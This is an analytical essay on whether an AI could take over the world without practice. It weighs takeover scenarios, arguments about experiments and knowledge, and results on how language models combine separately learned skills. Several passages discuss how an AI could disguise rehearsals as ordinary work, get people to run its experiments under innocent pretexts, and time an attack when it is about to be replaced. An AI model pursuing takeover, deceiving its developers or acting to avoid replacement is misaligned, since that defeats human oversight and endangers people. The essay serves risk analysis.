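# Zero-shot performance on new composite tasks and the argument that an AI takeover would need practice

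## What the no-practice objection claims

The no-practice objection is that an AI would fail at seizing power because it could not rehearse the attempt and learn from its failures. In an AI takeover, an AI system would gain control over human affairs that people could not take back. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about what AI systems will want and what they will be able to do. The objection is about AI systems' abilities.

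People who make the objection usually have in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability or better across most intellectual work. They can grant that such a system would be clever, and even hostile. They argue that cleverness is a poor substitute for experience, and that nobody can have experience of an AI takeover before attempting one.

### How AI systems acquire skills

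Whether the objection is right depends a good deal on where an AI system's abilities come from. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In deep learning, an algorithm sets the weights by making many small corrections.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it predicts the next word across an enormous quantity of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The result is a bit like a person who has read every cookbook in the library but has never cooked. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A child learns to ride a bicycle in a similar way, by trying, falling and trying again, because explanations of balance help very little.

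Reinforcement learning works best where attempts take little time and effort and the score is clear. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned Go in about a day, but in that time it played far more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime. Sample efficiency measures how few attempts or examples a learner needs. People are very sample-efficient. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of learning to drive in a few dozen hours, but suggests that the phrase may be a crude label for several different abilities. That seems right, and it matters here because a system might need vast amounts of data during training and still adapt quickly within a single conversation.

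A dinner for twelve illustrates the remaining terms. A component skill is an ability the cook already has and can use alone, such as chopping vegetables, making a sauce or keeping track of time. The dinner is a composite task because it needs several component skills together or in sequence. If the cook has never made such a dinner and has no worked example to follow, the first attempt is zero-shot. A practice run is an attempt at the whole task, or a close copy of it, whose outcome the cook can learn from before the attempt that counts. A trial dinner for the family the week before would be a practice run. Ten years of chopping onions would not be, though it surely helps. Most of the argument over the no-practice objection is about how much this kind of experience with component skills helps.

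### The argument, premise by premise

The objection lives mostly in forum posts, and their authors don't set it out formally. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Seizing power over the world has no training examples, because no person or machine has ever done it.
2. Deep learning becomes reliable at a task only through many tries at that task, with feedback.
3. People would notice practice runs at seizing power and would stop them.
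4. So the first real attempt would be the first attempt of any kind, and it would fail.

Both sides mostly agree that there are no examples of a world takeover. PauseAI's *AI takeover*, a page by a group that campaigns against this risk, grants that no single person has ever controlled the whole world, though some dictators came close. PauseAI thinks a superintelligent AI would probably succeed anyway, because of advantages such as speed. Still, "no examples" is a little too strong. A commenter under *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that there is military science, a science of winning elections, and a small literature on seizing power in a dictatorship. There is no general study of takeover. A language model's pretraining text therefore contains plenty about parts of the task and smaller versions of it, but no record of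 anyone completing the whole task.

Premise 3, that people would catch the practice runs, holds for a rehearsal that resembles an attack, but not obviously for one that takes place in simulation or passes as ordinary work. A failed attempt by one system would put people on alert, but it would also leave a record that the next system could read.

The objection depends most on premise 2, which is also the premise that experiments can test. If models that have practised only the component skills do well on composite tasks at the first try, then practising the whole task is not necessary for competence, and the premise is false as stated. The premise looks plausible if models instead fail whenever familiar skills appear in a new combination. Evidence about zero-shot performance can't settle whether people would notice a rehearsal.

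The argument also has a gap, because premise 2 is about reliability, the conclusion is about failure, and an unreliable system sometimes succeeds. To conclude that the AI would fail, the objector must also assume that a few early mistakes are enough to defeat an attempt to seize power. That may well be true, but it depends on the world's defences, and facts about deep learning don't establish it.

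### Slow experiments in the physical world

Much of the sceptical writing began as a reply to one scenario in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, published in June 2022. In the scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once.

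A week later, Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* (2022) pointed out that the sketch assumes the AI could carry out every step without the trial and error that human inventors need. To estimate how much trial and error might be needed, Sokolsky looked at how long new technologies took when inventors had little earlier work to build on. The Wright brothers took 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass manufacture came 23 years after that. Submarines took 63 years to go from a proof of concept to sinking a warship. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass production, and LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for commercial lighting.

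Sokolsky argues that famous fast projects don't count against the objection because they built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, but that was in the 1940s, long after the first aeroplane. A machine for building "diamondoid bacteria" would have no such earlier work to build on. Sokolsky accepts that an AGI would think far better than people and would never sleep, but argues that it would need people to carry out its experiments and could go only as fast as they did. Sokolsky predicts that it will be at least 30 years before an AGI could rely on robots and do without people in its supply chains.

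The number is less reliable than the point behind it, because the list is short and the result depends heavily on the start date chosen for each invention. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. Vaccines based on mRNA appear on both sides of the comparison, as a technology that took 36 years and as Moderna's COVID vaccine, which took 45 days. One commenter objected that submarines stalled for lack of interest, so a fair estimate would start when people began working on them deliberately, and added that other inventions had to wait for better materials. An AGI would start with everything people have already learned, and nobody knows how many of its projects would resemble the Wright brothers' work and how many would resemble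 the P-80.

It remains true that knowledge of a physical process often comes from running it. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that weapons likewise require prolonged testing and know-how that engineers pick up by doing the work, and cites the roughly fifteen years that the F-35 fighter took from initial design to production at scale. An AI that designed a lethal bacterium would want it to work the first time, so it would have to test it on living things, including humans. The paper also explains that AlphaZero is a bad guide because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let a program generate its own feedback without limit, whereas a scientist cannot "research against itself". How far knowledge and calculation could replace experiments is a separate dispute.

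The need for secrecy makes all of this harder. In a comment on another sceptical post, *We will be around in 30 years*, Gunnar Zarncke wrote that the AGI "has to get it right on the first try", just as its makers do. To learn physics, it would have to run many experiments undetected.

At the end of the essay, though, Sokolsky predicts that an AGI would destroy us after spending decades persuading humanity to hand over supply chains and let it run complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards. The AI would get its practice openly and with permission. Sokolsky therefore accepts that a successful takeover needs trial and error, but rejects the idea that people would stop the AI from practicing. The essay argues that a takeover would be slow, not that it would fail.

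Sokolsky's case is also mainly about inventing things, and a plan built on existing technology would need fewer laboratory experiments. Sokolsky considers some such plans, including tricking a government into a nuclear launch, and replies that people could already do this without AI, so an AGI would raise the risk only somewhat in the short term. That reply seems to dismiss the risk too quickly. The commenter who raised the submarines answered that a nation state determined to do any of the things on Sokolsky's list would worry them far more than "somewhat".

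### Skills that nobody trained

The objection can also be based on how an AI is trained. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* (2022), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argues that software developers fix the faults that matter for a program's job and leave the rest, because nobody looks for them. By this reasoning, the developers of an AI for making paperclips will have fixed the faults that affect paperclip production, but not those in its handling of geopolitics.

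titotal's best example is a backflip. Take a perfect reasoner that has read every manual on backflips, put it in a robot body, and it will still not land one on the first try. titotal thinks that any plan for world domination must contain "backflip steps", steps for which the available data are not enough, so that the AI simply has to roll the dice. Running a secret conspiracy across the globe is one of them, since there is no training set for it. The comparison with machine-learning successes is similar to the one in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*. Programs mastered Go within months because they could play against themselves. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected, partly because rare events on real roads supply experience slowly, and titotal expects most of the work of a takeover to look like driving.

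Two replies came up in that discussion. The first was that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses, so it would avoid plans that need a backflip or would get somebody to train it in backflips under an innocent pretext. titotal answered that a long plan involving many unpredictable people can't avoid such steps. The second reply was that intelligent people learn new fields by reading, without special training, and that a system that couldn't do this would hardly count as a general intelligence. titotal's side answered that minds differ in what they can learn, and that an AGI might be brilliant at science but hopeless at long-term planning.

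titotal's most important point in the thread was a concession that an AI trained across a huge number of domains is "far, far, far more likely to succeed at takeover" than one trained for a narrow purpose such as mathematics. titotal doubted that broad training would work well and expected it to leave gaps in the AI's abilities in any case. But the concession matters because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train AI in planning, negotiation, computer security and the management of large projects. If they do, the AI will have been trained in the component skills of a takeover, though not in combining them.

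*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that it isn't evident why anyone would build an AGI to manage large numbers of people, or how they would train it to, and questions whether social skill comes automatically with problem-solving. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) assumes the opposite. In its scenario, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, which gives Alex a general understanding of the world that it can apply to novel problems. Cotra presents this as a premise. In 2022 neither side had much evidence. titotal described the machine learning of the day as extraordinarily stupid at things outside its training, but that was a claim about the systems of the time, and it may not hold for newer ones.

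### A strong version and a weak version

Sceptics conflate two claims. The strong version is that an AI could not take over without practice. The weak version is that it could, but that an attempt would probably fail, or that the AI would think its chances too low to try.

Both the strong and weak versions of the objection appear in the comments under *We will be around in 30 years*. One commenter applies the strong version to a single technology, claiming that no designer could make powerful nanotechnology work on the first try without a physically impossible amount of computing power. Another participant offers the weak version, which is much easier to believe. Asked to imagine being an AGI and plotting to take control, this participant reports that the plans had a moderate chance of success and a high chance of ending in disconnection.

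The strong version is doubtful as a general claim about hard tasks, even without experiments on AI. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* discusses the corresponding worry about humanity, that we will get only one try at building superintelligence safely. It uses the example of space probes, which engineers can't go and fix after launch. The example mostly shows how easily such missions fail, but with extreme preparation they do sometimes succeed. A defender of the strong version can fairly reply that probe engineers test every part on the ground and learn from earlier probes. But the argument is then about practice at the parts and at similar tasks, rather than at the whole task, and an AI could have plenty of both.

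The weak version comes in degrees, so it needs numbers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has used a form of it in judging the risk from its own systems. The part about whether an attempt is worth making also depends on something other than skill. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success. Let *G* be the value it puts on success, *F* the value it puts on the situation after a failure, and *W* the value of waiting. If it simply weighs outcomes by their probability, it attempts a takeover when

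*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 100 and *F* is 0. If waiting is worth 60, because the AI expects to grow more capable in the meantime, it needs a better than 60% chance of success to justify attacking. If waiting is worth only 5, because a rival system is about to overtake the AI or its developers are about to replace it, a 6% chance is enough. Low reliability therefore deters a patient AI much more than a desperate one. titotal expects there to be desperate AIs, whose early attacks will fail and serve as warnings.

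One clear case of a system doing a difficult composite task on the first try, with no practice at anything close to it, would refute the strong version for tasks of that kind. It would be little evidence against the weak version. Challenging that version would require data on how often systems succeed on the first try, how quickly the rate falls as tasks get longer and less familiar, and what happens when somebody is trying to stop them.

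## Whether knowledge can replace practice

An AI that has never rehearsed a takeover might still know a great deal about the world it would act in. If that knowledge can replace practice, the no-practice objection is much weaker. But practice helps in several ways, and knowledge might replace only some of them.

Suppose the cook who has to make dinner for twelve holds a trial dinner a week before. The cook gets four things out of it:

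1. Facts about the environment. The oven turns out to run hot.
2. Fluent execution. The cook gets quicker at boning fish and no longer has to think about each cut.
3. Experience of how skills interact. The cook can make a sauce and can carve a joint, but the sauce burns during the carving.
4. Knowledge of one's own odds. The soufflé collapses, so the cook learns not to stake the evening on it.

Most of the theoretical argument is about facts, and about whether somebody who had all of them would still need to practise.

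### Working out good moves from the rules

Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023) makes the clearest case that knowledge can replace practice. It argues against the view that trial and error is the only way to become good at certain things.

The argument starts from heuristics, or rules of thumb. A heuristic has the form "in this environment, with this goal, this action tends to work". Call the environment *E*, the goal *G* and the good heuristics *H*. Ruthenis's claim is that *E* and *G* are enough to work out *H*:

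*H* = *f*(*E*, *G*).

Anyone who fully knows *E* already knows what each action would lead to. People who insist on practice must think there is a third ingredient, a set of training scenarios *T* showing what happened when somebody tried various actions, but *T* can't add any information to full knowledge of *E*.

Ruthenis's main example is tic-tac-toe. If you had forgotten the game and somebody explained the rules again, you would see almost at once, without playing a few hundred random games, that the centre is a good opening move. It keeps the most options open because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. Similarly, a mathematician who hears some new theorems in a familiar field doesn't learn to use them by writing down random strings of symbols and checking which ones are valid. Some playing around may follow, but most of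 the work is over once the mathematician sees how the theorems fit with everything else. A commenter on the companion essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* contrasts this with how animals learn. An animal has to eat a new fruit to find out whether it is good, whereas a person can work out how to play a new game from a description.

Ruthenis thinks practice seems indispensable because it is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, since nobody tells us the rules in real life. People also have both fast habits and slow deliberate reasoning, and the slow reasoning is often useless even when it is correct. Nobody can win a brawl by reasoning about each muscle, for example. A superintelligent AI would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to handle domains it never trained on, such as manipulating people, on the first try.

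The argument is hard to fault logically, partly because it assumes so much. If "knowing the environment" includes knowing what every action leads to, then the AI has nothing left to learn from trials. A sceptic can accept the formula and still say that the AI won't know *E*, or that it will know *E* but be unable to compute *f*.

### Facts that nobody has written down

One commenter answered Ruthenis with the example of a pinball machine. A real table has surface irregularities and bumper wear that a photograph doesn't show, so no intelligence, however great, could play a particular table at expert level zero-shot from a photograph alone.

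The same commenter conceded that careful measurement could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, though never to zero. A human expert needs thousands of games to master a table, but a cleverer player could film a ball rolling across it from several directions at several speeds, and bounce the ball off each bumper a few times. Ruthenis replied that this was the core of the essay: experience is useful only because it reveals how the environment works, so practice is unnecessary if sensors can reveal the same thing.

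Ruthenis similarly said that engineers could learn everything they need from small experiments, including many that don't involve rockets, and then build a full-sized rocket that works the first time. They don't do this, Ruthenis said, because it would cost far too much. The rocket is hypothetical, however, and another commenter had already complained that the essay contains no real example of a major technology that people developed without trying it out.

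The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly answers that complaint. Its page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* points out that people experiment constantly when experiments are cheap, as in software, and plan much more carefully when experiments are expensive, as with space probes. We therefore can't infer how much trial and error people needed in the past from how much they used. This weakens Sokolsky's historical argument, since the inventors on his list may have relied on trial and error, such as crashing aeroplanes, because it was easier than thinking for longer.

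The site also lists ways to make up for slow testing with more thinking. A fast thinker can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many poor tests in parallel, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It can also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true. That last method seems especially relevant to a plan that has to succeed the first time, because the planner doesn't need to know which guess is true, though it only works if one of them is. Even so, according to the site, a civilisation of brilliant minds must sometimes wait for experimental results.

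Thinking can extract only so much from the wrong data. Yudkowsky wrote, in the story "That Alien Message", that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. titotal, the physicist behind the backflip example, replied that a video like that contains almost no evidence about what gravity is. The apples in it all fall the same way and show no sign of attracting each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Measuring that attraction takes a deliberate experiment. To do it in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

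titotal admits that no real AGI would be so short of information, and that is an important admission, because a language model doesn't have to rediscover gravity. It can read about it. The companion site uses Einstein for the opposite lesson, that a good enough thinker can get a theory out of very little data. Einstein's theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it during the eclipse of 1919. But astronomers had measured that orbit with great precision over a long period, so the case fits titotal's point as well. Einstein didn't have to run the experiment because other people had already collected the right observations.

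The cook in my example could therefore use a thermometer instead of a trial dinner, but somebody would still have to put it in the oven. Scanning a pinball table isn't practice, because nobody plays the game. To that extent, Ruthenis is right and the no-practice objection overstates the need for practice. But the scan requires access to the table, and an AI that needed cameras over it would have to persuade somebody to install them.

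### Games that stay unpredictable

The commenter with the pinball machine cited Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), but Heninger's argument is about a different problem. His table is idealized, with no friction or slope, and the player knows everything about it. It has only three round disks, with radii of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, and the goal is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks.

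Nobody can aim a ball perfectly. If the ball arrives a small distance *d* away from where the player intended, it meets the curved edge of the disk at an angle that is off by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this to 2*d*/*R*. When the ball reaches the next disk, the error is at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which with these measurements is 5*d*. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, after twelve bounces it is 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss. Aiming a hundred times more precisely would allow only about three more bounces.

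Practice doesn't help here either, though this is sometimes treated as an argument for it. Somebody who had played a million games on Heninger's table would lose the ball just as surely as a newcomer. The calculation shows that nobody can reliably carry out certain steps, so a plan that includes one has to rely on luck.

Good players avoid those steps. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back. A commenter under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* took this to be the whole point of intelligence, which they saw as less about predicting the world than about steering it towards outcomes you want. An AI planning a takeover would presumably also prefer predictable steps. But unlike a pinball table, people defending themselves would try to make the AI's situation less predictable.

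### Rules that are too hard to compute with

Even someone who knows all the rules may still have most of the work to do. This is hard to see in tic-tac-toe because the game is so small that a computer can go through all of its roughly 255,000 possible games. With correct play every opening leads to a draw, but a corner opening gives the opponent more chances to go wrong than the centre does. Only one of the eight replies to a corner opening avoids a loss, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre opening. Counting the lines through each square is a quick way to find a good move, but to find the move with the most losing replies you have to look at how the games go. Ruthenis claims only that the centre square is "pretty good" and perhaps not optimal.

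The rules of chess fit on a page or two and neither player has any hidden information, so the rules determine the best move in every position. Yet nobody knows the best opening move, or whether White can force a win, because there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. In Ruthenis's terms, we know *E* and *G* perfectly and *f* exists, but nobody can compute *f*.

AlphaZero practiced Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules, so the games couldn't teach it any new facts about Go. It used them to compute good moves that the rules already implied. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument that *T* adds nothing, because a mind with limited time may need *T* even though it adds no information.

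Physics has the same problem. Since 1926 physicists have had the Schrödinger equation, which governs the behaviour of electrons in a solid. Suppose they applied it directly to the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt, using a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. Each electron could be at any of 1,000 points, so a full description would take 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, again more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists instead use approximations and check them against experiments. A commenter under Ruthenis's essay argued that large systems at this scale are cheaper to build and test than to simulate.

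Another commenter made the point more generally. Newton's laws are a coarse model that works well for planets, so nobody has to calculate an orbit from quantum mechanics. Rocket engines, stock markets and world politics have no such model. Most experimentation goes into building a usable model, and even then it only works in certain circumstances. The lack of a ready model is a more worrying problem for a takeover than the pinball problem, because a takeover would depend heavily on how governments and crowds behave.

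The AI could still succeed without playing perfectly. A chess program only has to find better moves than its opponent, and programs have beaten the best human players for decades even though nobody has solved the game. The AI could also practise in simulation, but that would teach it to win in the simulated world, which is the same as the real game for Go but might be quite different from real politics.

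### What AlphaFold shows

Both sides cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as evidence for their view. Biologists had struggled with this problem for decades, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 did far better than any earlier system. Yudkowsky remarked that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that this objection has become less common since.

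Ruthenis takes AlphaFold to show that existing data was already enough to determine how proteins fold, but people had failed to extract the answer. Existing data on physics and chemistry might likewise be enough to determine the design of tiny machines. Ruthenis calls this a matter of informal judgement, but sees no strong reason to think that protein folding is a special case.

Sokolsky emphasizes how much the same program still couldn't do. The version that *Contra EY* discusses predicted a single stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape with conditions such as acidity. According to the essay, the program also couldn't handle complexes of several proteins, or the metals and other small molecules that attach to proteins. Sokolsky concludes that designing a protein factory without experiments is a huge leap from predicting simple structures, and expects an AGI to need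 decades of laboratory work to close the gap.

Part of that list is out of date. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including metal ions, so some of the gaps closed within a couple of years. The broader complaint still holds, because predicting a shape is much easier than designing a machine that works. Drug development is an example. A commenter under Ruthenis's essay noted that machine learning helps companies choose promising molecules, but that most new drugs still fail, many of them in rats and mice.

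I think AlphaFold is weaker evidence for Ruthenis than it first appears. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one by one. It's impressive that it didn't need a new experiment for each new protein, but it had learned from solved examples of exactly the task it would do. There are no solved examples of protein factories or AI takeovers.

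### One task at a time, or many at once

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished between two ways of building AI systems. Developers can optimise a system for each task separately, as they did with the programs that play Go and StarCraft. Or they can build a system that picks up new tasks with little or no specific training, by generalising from other tasks. Ngo compares the first approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that still needs somebody to design each appliance. His example of the second is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After pretraining alone, it achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks without any training on them.

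These are ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero trained against itself and then played other opponents, and you could call that one task or two.

Ngo expects the task-by-task approach to work well wherever there is plenty of data, and expected it to be the first approach to produce superhuman self-driving cars. He expects it to fail for jobs like that of a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the industry, the rivals, the government and how all of them will change. Developers can't simulate that well enough to generate training data, and there are very few chief executives to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning may need billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Ngo therefore expects that an AI able to run a company will have learned its skills on other tasks with more data. He thinks people likewise do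 office work by reusing what they learned from evolution and childhood, which trained them on quite different things.

In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explains why data should make such a difference. A system can rely on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain. If the task is long, the range of situations is wide, or there is little data, memorising isn't enough, and the system has to "get more out of less".

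Seizing power looks much more like running a company than like playing Go. The no-practice objection is strong against a system that developers optimised for each task separately, since nobody would have optimised it for a takeover. Against a system that generalises, pointing to the lack of training would not be enough. The objector would also have to explain why the system could generalise to running a company but not to a takeover. The explanation may be that chief executives can recover from mistakes, and that most of the people they deal with aren't trying to shut them down.

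Ngo's argument is about which kind of system could do such jobs. It isn't evidence that anyone will build one, or that its generalisation will be reliable.

### How much of practice is replaceable

Ruthenis and the companion site have shown that attempting the whole task is only one way to learn the relevant facts, and often a wasteful one. But some facts require contact with the world, as the critics have shown, and better reasoning reduces the amount of contact needed without eliminating it. The hardest facts to get in advance are probably about the defenders. An AI can read how governments handled past coups and cyberattacks, but it can't measure their response to an AI takeover the way one measures a pinball table.

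Neither side has shown that knowledge can replace fluent execution. Ruthenis concedes that it can't in a brawl, and AlphaZero became fluent by playing an immense number of games. However, an AI can sometimes practise in simulation, practise the component skills separately, or choose tasks slow enough for deliberate reasoning. These options might cover much of a takeover, which would involve more emails and code than physical fighting.

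These arguments pay the least attention to whether an AI could know its own odds of success, although an AI deciding whether to attack would depend on that knowledge. Theory can sometimes supply it. Heninger, for example, worked out the twelve-bounce limit without using a table. But if the AI's model of the world is wrong, its estimate of success will be wrong too, and more reasoning with the same model may not reveal the mistake. Small errors about each step can also produce a large error about the whole plan. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and the AI gives each an independent 95% chance, it will estimate its overall chance at about 60%. If the true figure for each step is 85%, the overall chance is about 20%. None of these arguments shows that an AI could tell the two cases apart without practice.

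That leaves experience of how skills interact. Ruthenis's formula covers it in principle, because the cook could have predicted the burnt sauce from facts they already knew about sauces and carving. The cook failed to put those facts together in time, and we can't infer from the formula whether an AI would do better. Researchers can test this by training a model on each skill separately and keeping the combination out of its data.

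## Training experiments with combinations kept out of the data

To test whether a model can combine skills it learned separately, we need to know that it has never seen them combined. This is very hard to establish for a finished language model, because developers rarely publish the pretraining text, and it is too large for anyone to find every close copy of a test problem in it. Researchers call the presence of such copies contamination. A contaminated model may be reproducing an answer from its training text when it seems to be working one out.

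Training experiments avoid most of this problem because the researchers make up the task and control everything the model sees about it. They invent the component skills, teach them to the model, and choose which combinations to include in training. A combination of these skills that they leave out is called a held-out combination. A model that handles one does so without having practised it.

Keeping a combination out of the training data ensures that the model has not seen that particular combination, but the model has usually seen other things combined. Most of these experiments start from a pretrained model, which has already read a lot of code in which one function calls another.

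### Learning two functions separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way. Suppose *g* doubles the last letter of a word and *f* reverses the word. Then *g*(cat) is "catt" and *f*(*g*(cat)) is "ttac". Applying them in the wrong order would give "tacc". The real functions have meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model can't guess what they do.

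In the first of two training stages, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, each function's definition and had it work through examples. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, deleted the definitions, and trained the model on what remained. After that, the model had to apply a function such as func_16 given only its name.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model got a reward only if its final string was correct, and nobody showed it how to solve the problem. One copy of the model practised only single functions, while another practised pairs. The researchers split the functions into two groups, using one for this stage and the other for the test problems. The model had therefore learned the functions in the test but had never practised combining them.

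The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, but it solved less than 25% of pairs and almost no problems with three or more nested functions. It failed mainly at combining functions, because its errors on single functions were too rare to explain the drop. If it had a 90% chance of getting each function right and combined them perfectly, it would solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples.

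The copy that practised pairs did much better, solving 64% of the new pairs. Its accuracy on triples, which it had never practised, rose from 5% to about 30%, and its accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1% to 15%. Models that couldn't combine functions often ignored or misunderstood the nesting, but after practice on pairs, 55% of the failures came from getting a single function wrong.

The training method also mattered. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same pairs, training it to imitate correct worked solutions it had produced itself. It solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples.

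Some of the benefit carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic steps, but had practised combining steps only on strings, scored 35% on Countdown puzzles of the third difficulty level.

### Why separate skills often don't combine

Other experiments also find that knowing the parts of a task is a poor substitute for practice at combining them. For *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of thousands of invented people, using 39 relations such as spouse and business partner. The model's task was to combine facts it had memorised with facts it had just read. For example, a passage might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the question would ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model would have to find the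 editor in the passage and recall the partner from memory.

Cheng and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. After learning memory questions and reading questions separately, it answered only 35% of the easiest combined questions correctly. A version fine-tuned directly on combined questions got 90% of these right, and 76% when the questions used new sequences of familiar relations. But on relations that had appeared in no training question, it got 18%, while the model that had learned the skills separately got 24%, apparently because the directly trained model had memorised patterns of questions. The researchers call these last questions "zero-shot", which slightly overstates their novelty, since the model knew from pretraining what words like "advisor" mean.

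In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem required two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues suspect they failed because the training didn't reward combining skills. In their own experiment, the copy of the model trained only on single functions failed in the same way.

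He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. Their tasks involve data structures, the ways programs arrange stored information. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composite task might be to do that, then delete the first number and insert a 5 after the 2, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30.

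Practice at single operations often improved single operations but did little for composite tasks, whereas practice at composite tasks usually improved both. Single-operation practice helped slightly when the model had to repeat one operation many times, and barely at all when it had to switch between inserting and deleting. The gap between performance on single operations and on composite tasks was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. On these tasks, the model was almost perfect on individual steps, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same gap on the tasks with switching. In a small trial with software tools, practice at requests needing one tool call also didn't transfer well to requests needing several.

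He and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. Let *ε* be the model's error rate on the single steps it practised. Let *C* measure how badly the practice covers the situations that come up in the composite task. To compute *C*, take each situation, divide the number of times it is expected to occur in one error-free run of the composite task by its share of the practice data, and keep the largest result. Then

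probability of failure ≤ *C* × *ε*.

Suppose the model gets 1% of its practice steps wrong. If a composite task has ten steps, with the same mix of situations as the practice steps, then *C* is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. But suppose one situation comes up in every composite task and in only one of every thousand practice steps. Then *C* is at least 1,000, and the formula guarantees nothing, because the model could get that situation wrong every time and still get 99% of its practice steps right.

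That is roughly what happened to the cook with the burnt sauce. Someone who practises only sauces never has to make one while a joint needs carving. A takeover would presumably involve many situations like this, and an AI's record on the component skills would be of little use in predicting how it would handle them.

### Practising other combinations

Even if practice at single skills isn't enough, an earlier result suggested that a model doesn't have to practise the exact combination it will need. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each displaying one, two or three language skills. In the test, a version of Skill-Mix, a model has to write a short text that uses several named skills at once. The training texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical devices,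 such as metaphor, while the main test used skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense.

LLaMA-2-13B-Chat successfully combined three of these other skills 4% of the time before the training and 37% afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 8% to 49%. Training on texts with only one skill made the LLaMA model much better at showing one skill but left it at 5% on three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had picked up a "meta-skill" for combining. This ability was limited, since the LLaMA model still managed five skills only about 2% of the time. Novelty is also less certain here than with invented functions, because either model might have seen some of these combinations in its pretraining text.

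Experiments with invented tasks support the same conclusion. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reused 24 of the string functions and added ten rules for which earlier results each step receives. In *f*(*g*(*x*), *h*(*x*)), for example, the last step needs the results of both earlier ones. They fine-tuned a model on worked examples with three steps, then tested it on new four-step combinations, of which it got 4.8% right. Further reinforcement learning on single skills raised its score to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step combinations instead raised it to 42.6%.

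The effect also appears with real mathematics problems and somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to link two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original, unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%.

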